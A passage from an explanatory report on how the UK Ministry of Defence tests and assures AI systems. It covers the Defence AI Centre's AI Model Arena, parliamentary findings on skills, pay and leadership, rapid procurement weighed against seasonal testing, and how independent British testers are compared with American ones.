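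The Defence AI Centre, which coordinates AI work across the ministry, has begun a shared test service called the AI Model Arena, similar in purpose to Mystic Depot. It scores suppliers' models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to National Technology News' *Ministry of Defence develops new tool to evaluate AI solutions*. Government Technology's *Defence AI Centre launches AI Model Arena* adds that the service can assess up to 100 models at once and gives suppliers feedback. With so many entrants, the winner may lead partly by luck, so the centre should retest it on images that were not used in earlier feedback to suppliers.

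### Skills, money and senior attention

British officials have had some of the same difficulties as the Pentagon's assurance staff. In its January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, the House of Commons Defence Committee found a "say-do gap" between the ministry's enthusiasm for AI and its actions. Responsibility was scattered, and the head of the Defence AI Centre was a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier, with limited influence over the rest of defence. Some witnesses did not know where the centre was or whether it had premises.

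Witnesses disagreed about who should be responsible for AI. Two consultancies wanted a senior, named official to coordinate it. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought an official responsible only for AI would produce "a lot of conferences" and preferred to give the responsibility to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The committee similarly recommended that the chief lead a wider transformation of the forces, with AI as a major part.

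Pay was another obstacle. The committee quoted the historian Lawrence Freedman's evidence that some people would have to take a pay cut of almost half to accept important technology jobs in the civil service. The Second Permanent Secretary told MPs that a new pay framework offered the median private-sector rate and could add as much as £18,000 a year. Both could be right, because the best AI engineers earn far more than the median. For example, an engineer who could earn £90,000 elsewhere would still be £22,000 short with a basic ministry salary of £50,000 and the full £18,000 addition.

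The committee was mostly worried that the ministry was adopting AI too slowly, and wanted more tolerance of risk. It left out safety and reliability because a House of Lords committee had already examined them for autonomous weapons. Its evidence dates largely from early 2024, before the directive, and several witnesses worked for companies that sell AI to armed forces. The report is therefore better evidence about skills and leadership than about the quality of British tests.

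It also repeated a 2023 finding by the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that the ministry was "struggling to deliver" its largest digital programmes. The ministry had missed its 2022 target for a secret-level cloud computing service. Delays like this also affect testers, who need secure computers to run models on classified images.

The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's formal reply in April 2025 as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*. In October the Ministry of Defence described its progress on responsible AI as at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management still to close. More than half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some technical experts were supporting the responsible officers on top of their own main jobs. This had worked for certain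 projects, but the ministry expected to need more structured support as its use of AI grew.

Officials had expected the cost. "Responsible AI is not free", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), which list technical assurance among the things budgets must cover. That September, the responsible officers were still working out how to find staff and money for the work, according to the Ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). The October 2025 report relies on these officers' own statements about their organisations, so it is weaker evidence than an outside audit like GAO's, though the officers did admit to shortages.

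Senior leaders have since given AI more attention, mostly to speed up its use. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary and senior leaders wrote to all defence staff about adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). Since April, the ministry has been able to buy software and AI through a route that takes three months, compared with an earlier average of six and a half years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026).

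Three months can be too short for tests that depend on the seasons. A team that starts buying the drone in June cannot photograph British snow before September. It could still buy the drone on time and forbid flights over snow until testers have collected winter images. Whether teams do this will depend on how firmly the responsible officers apply the directive when their leaders want to move quickly.

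### Mandatory rules and independent testers

Britain requires assurance for a wider range of AI than the United States does. The binding American manual covers operational tests of some AI, while the British directive applies from initial research to disposal. Both allow exceptions and are departmental policy, so leaders can change them without new legislation. The ministry has promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review is due by November 2026.

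American law does more than the British directive to keep testers independent, through the services' separate test agencies and the operational test office. Its protections are weaker for new software programmes. The directive provides for a separate verification team but allows that team to come from within the programme. For projects with significant ethical risk, it recommends but does not require "independent ethics assurance". Other British safety rules still apply and may add independent checks for some systems.

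Dstl could supply outside testers, since it is separate from Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's main buyer, but the directive does not require programmes to use it. Nor does the directive create an official who must report test results directly to Parliament, as the American director does to Congress. Parliament relies for assurance on defence ministers, who are also responsible for getting the equipment into service.
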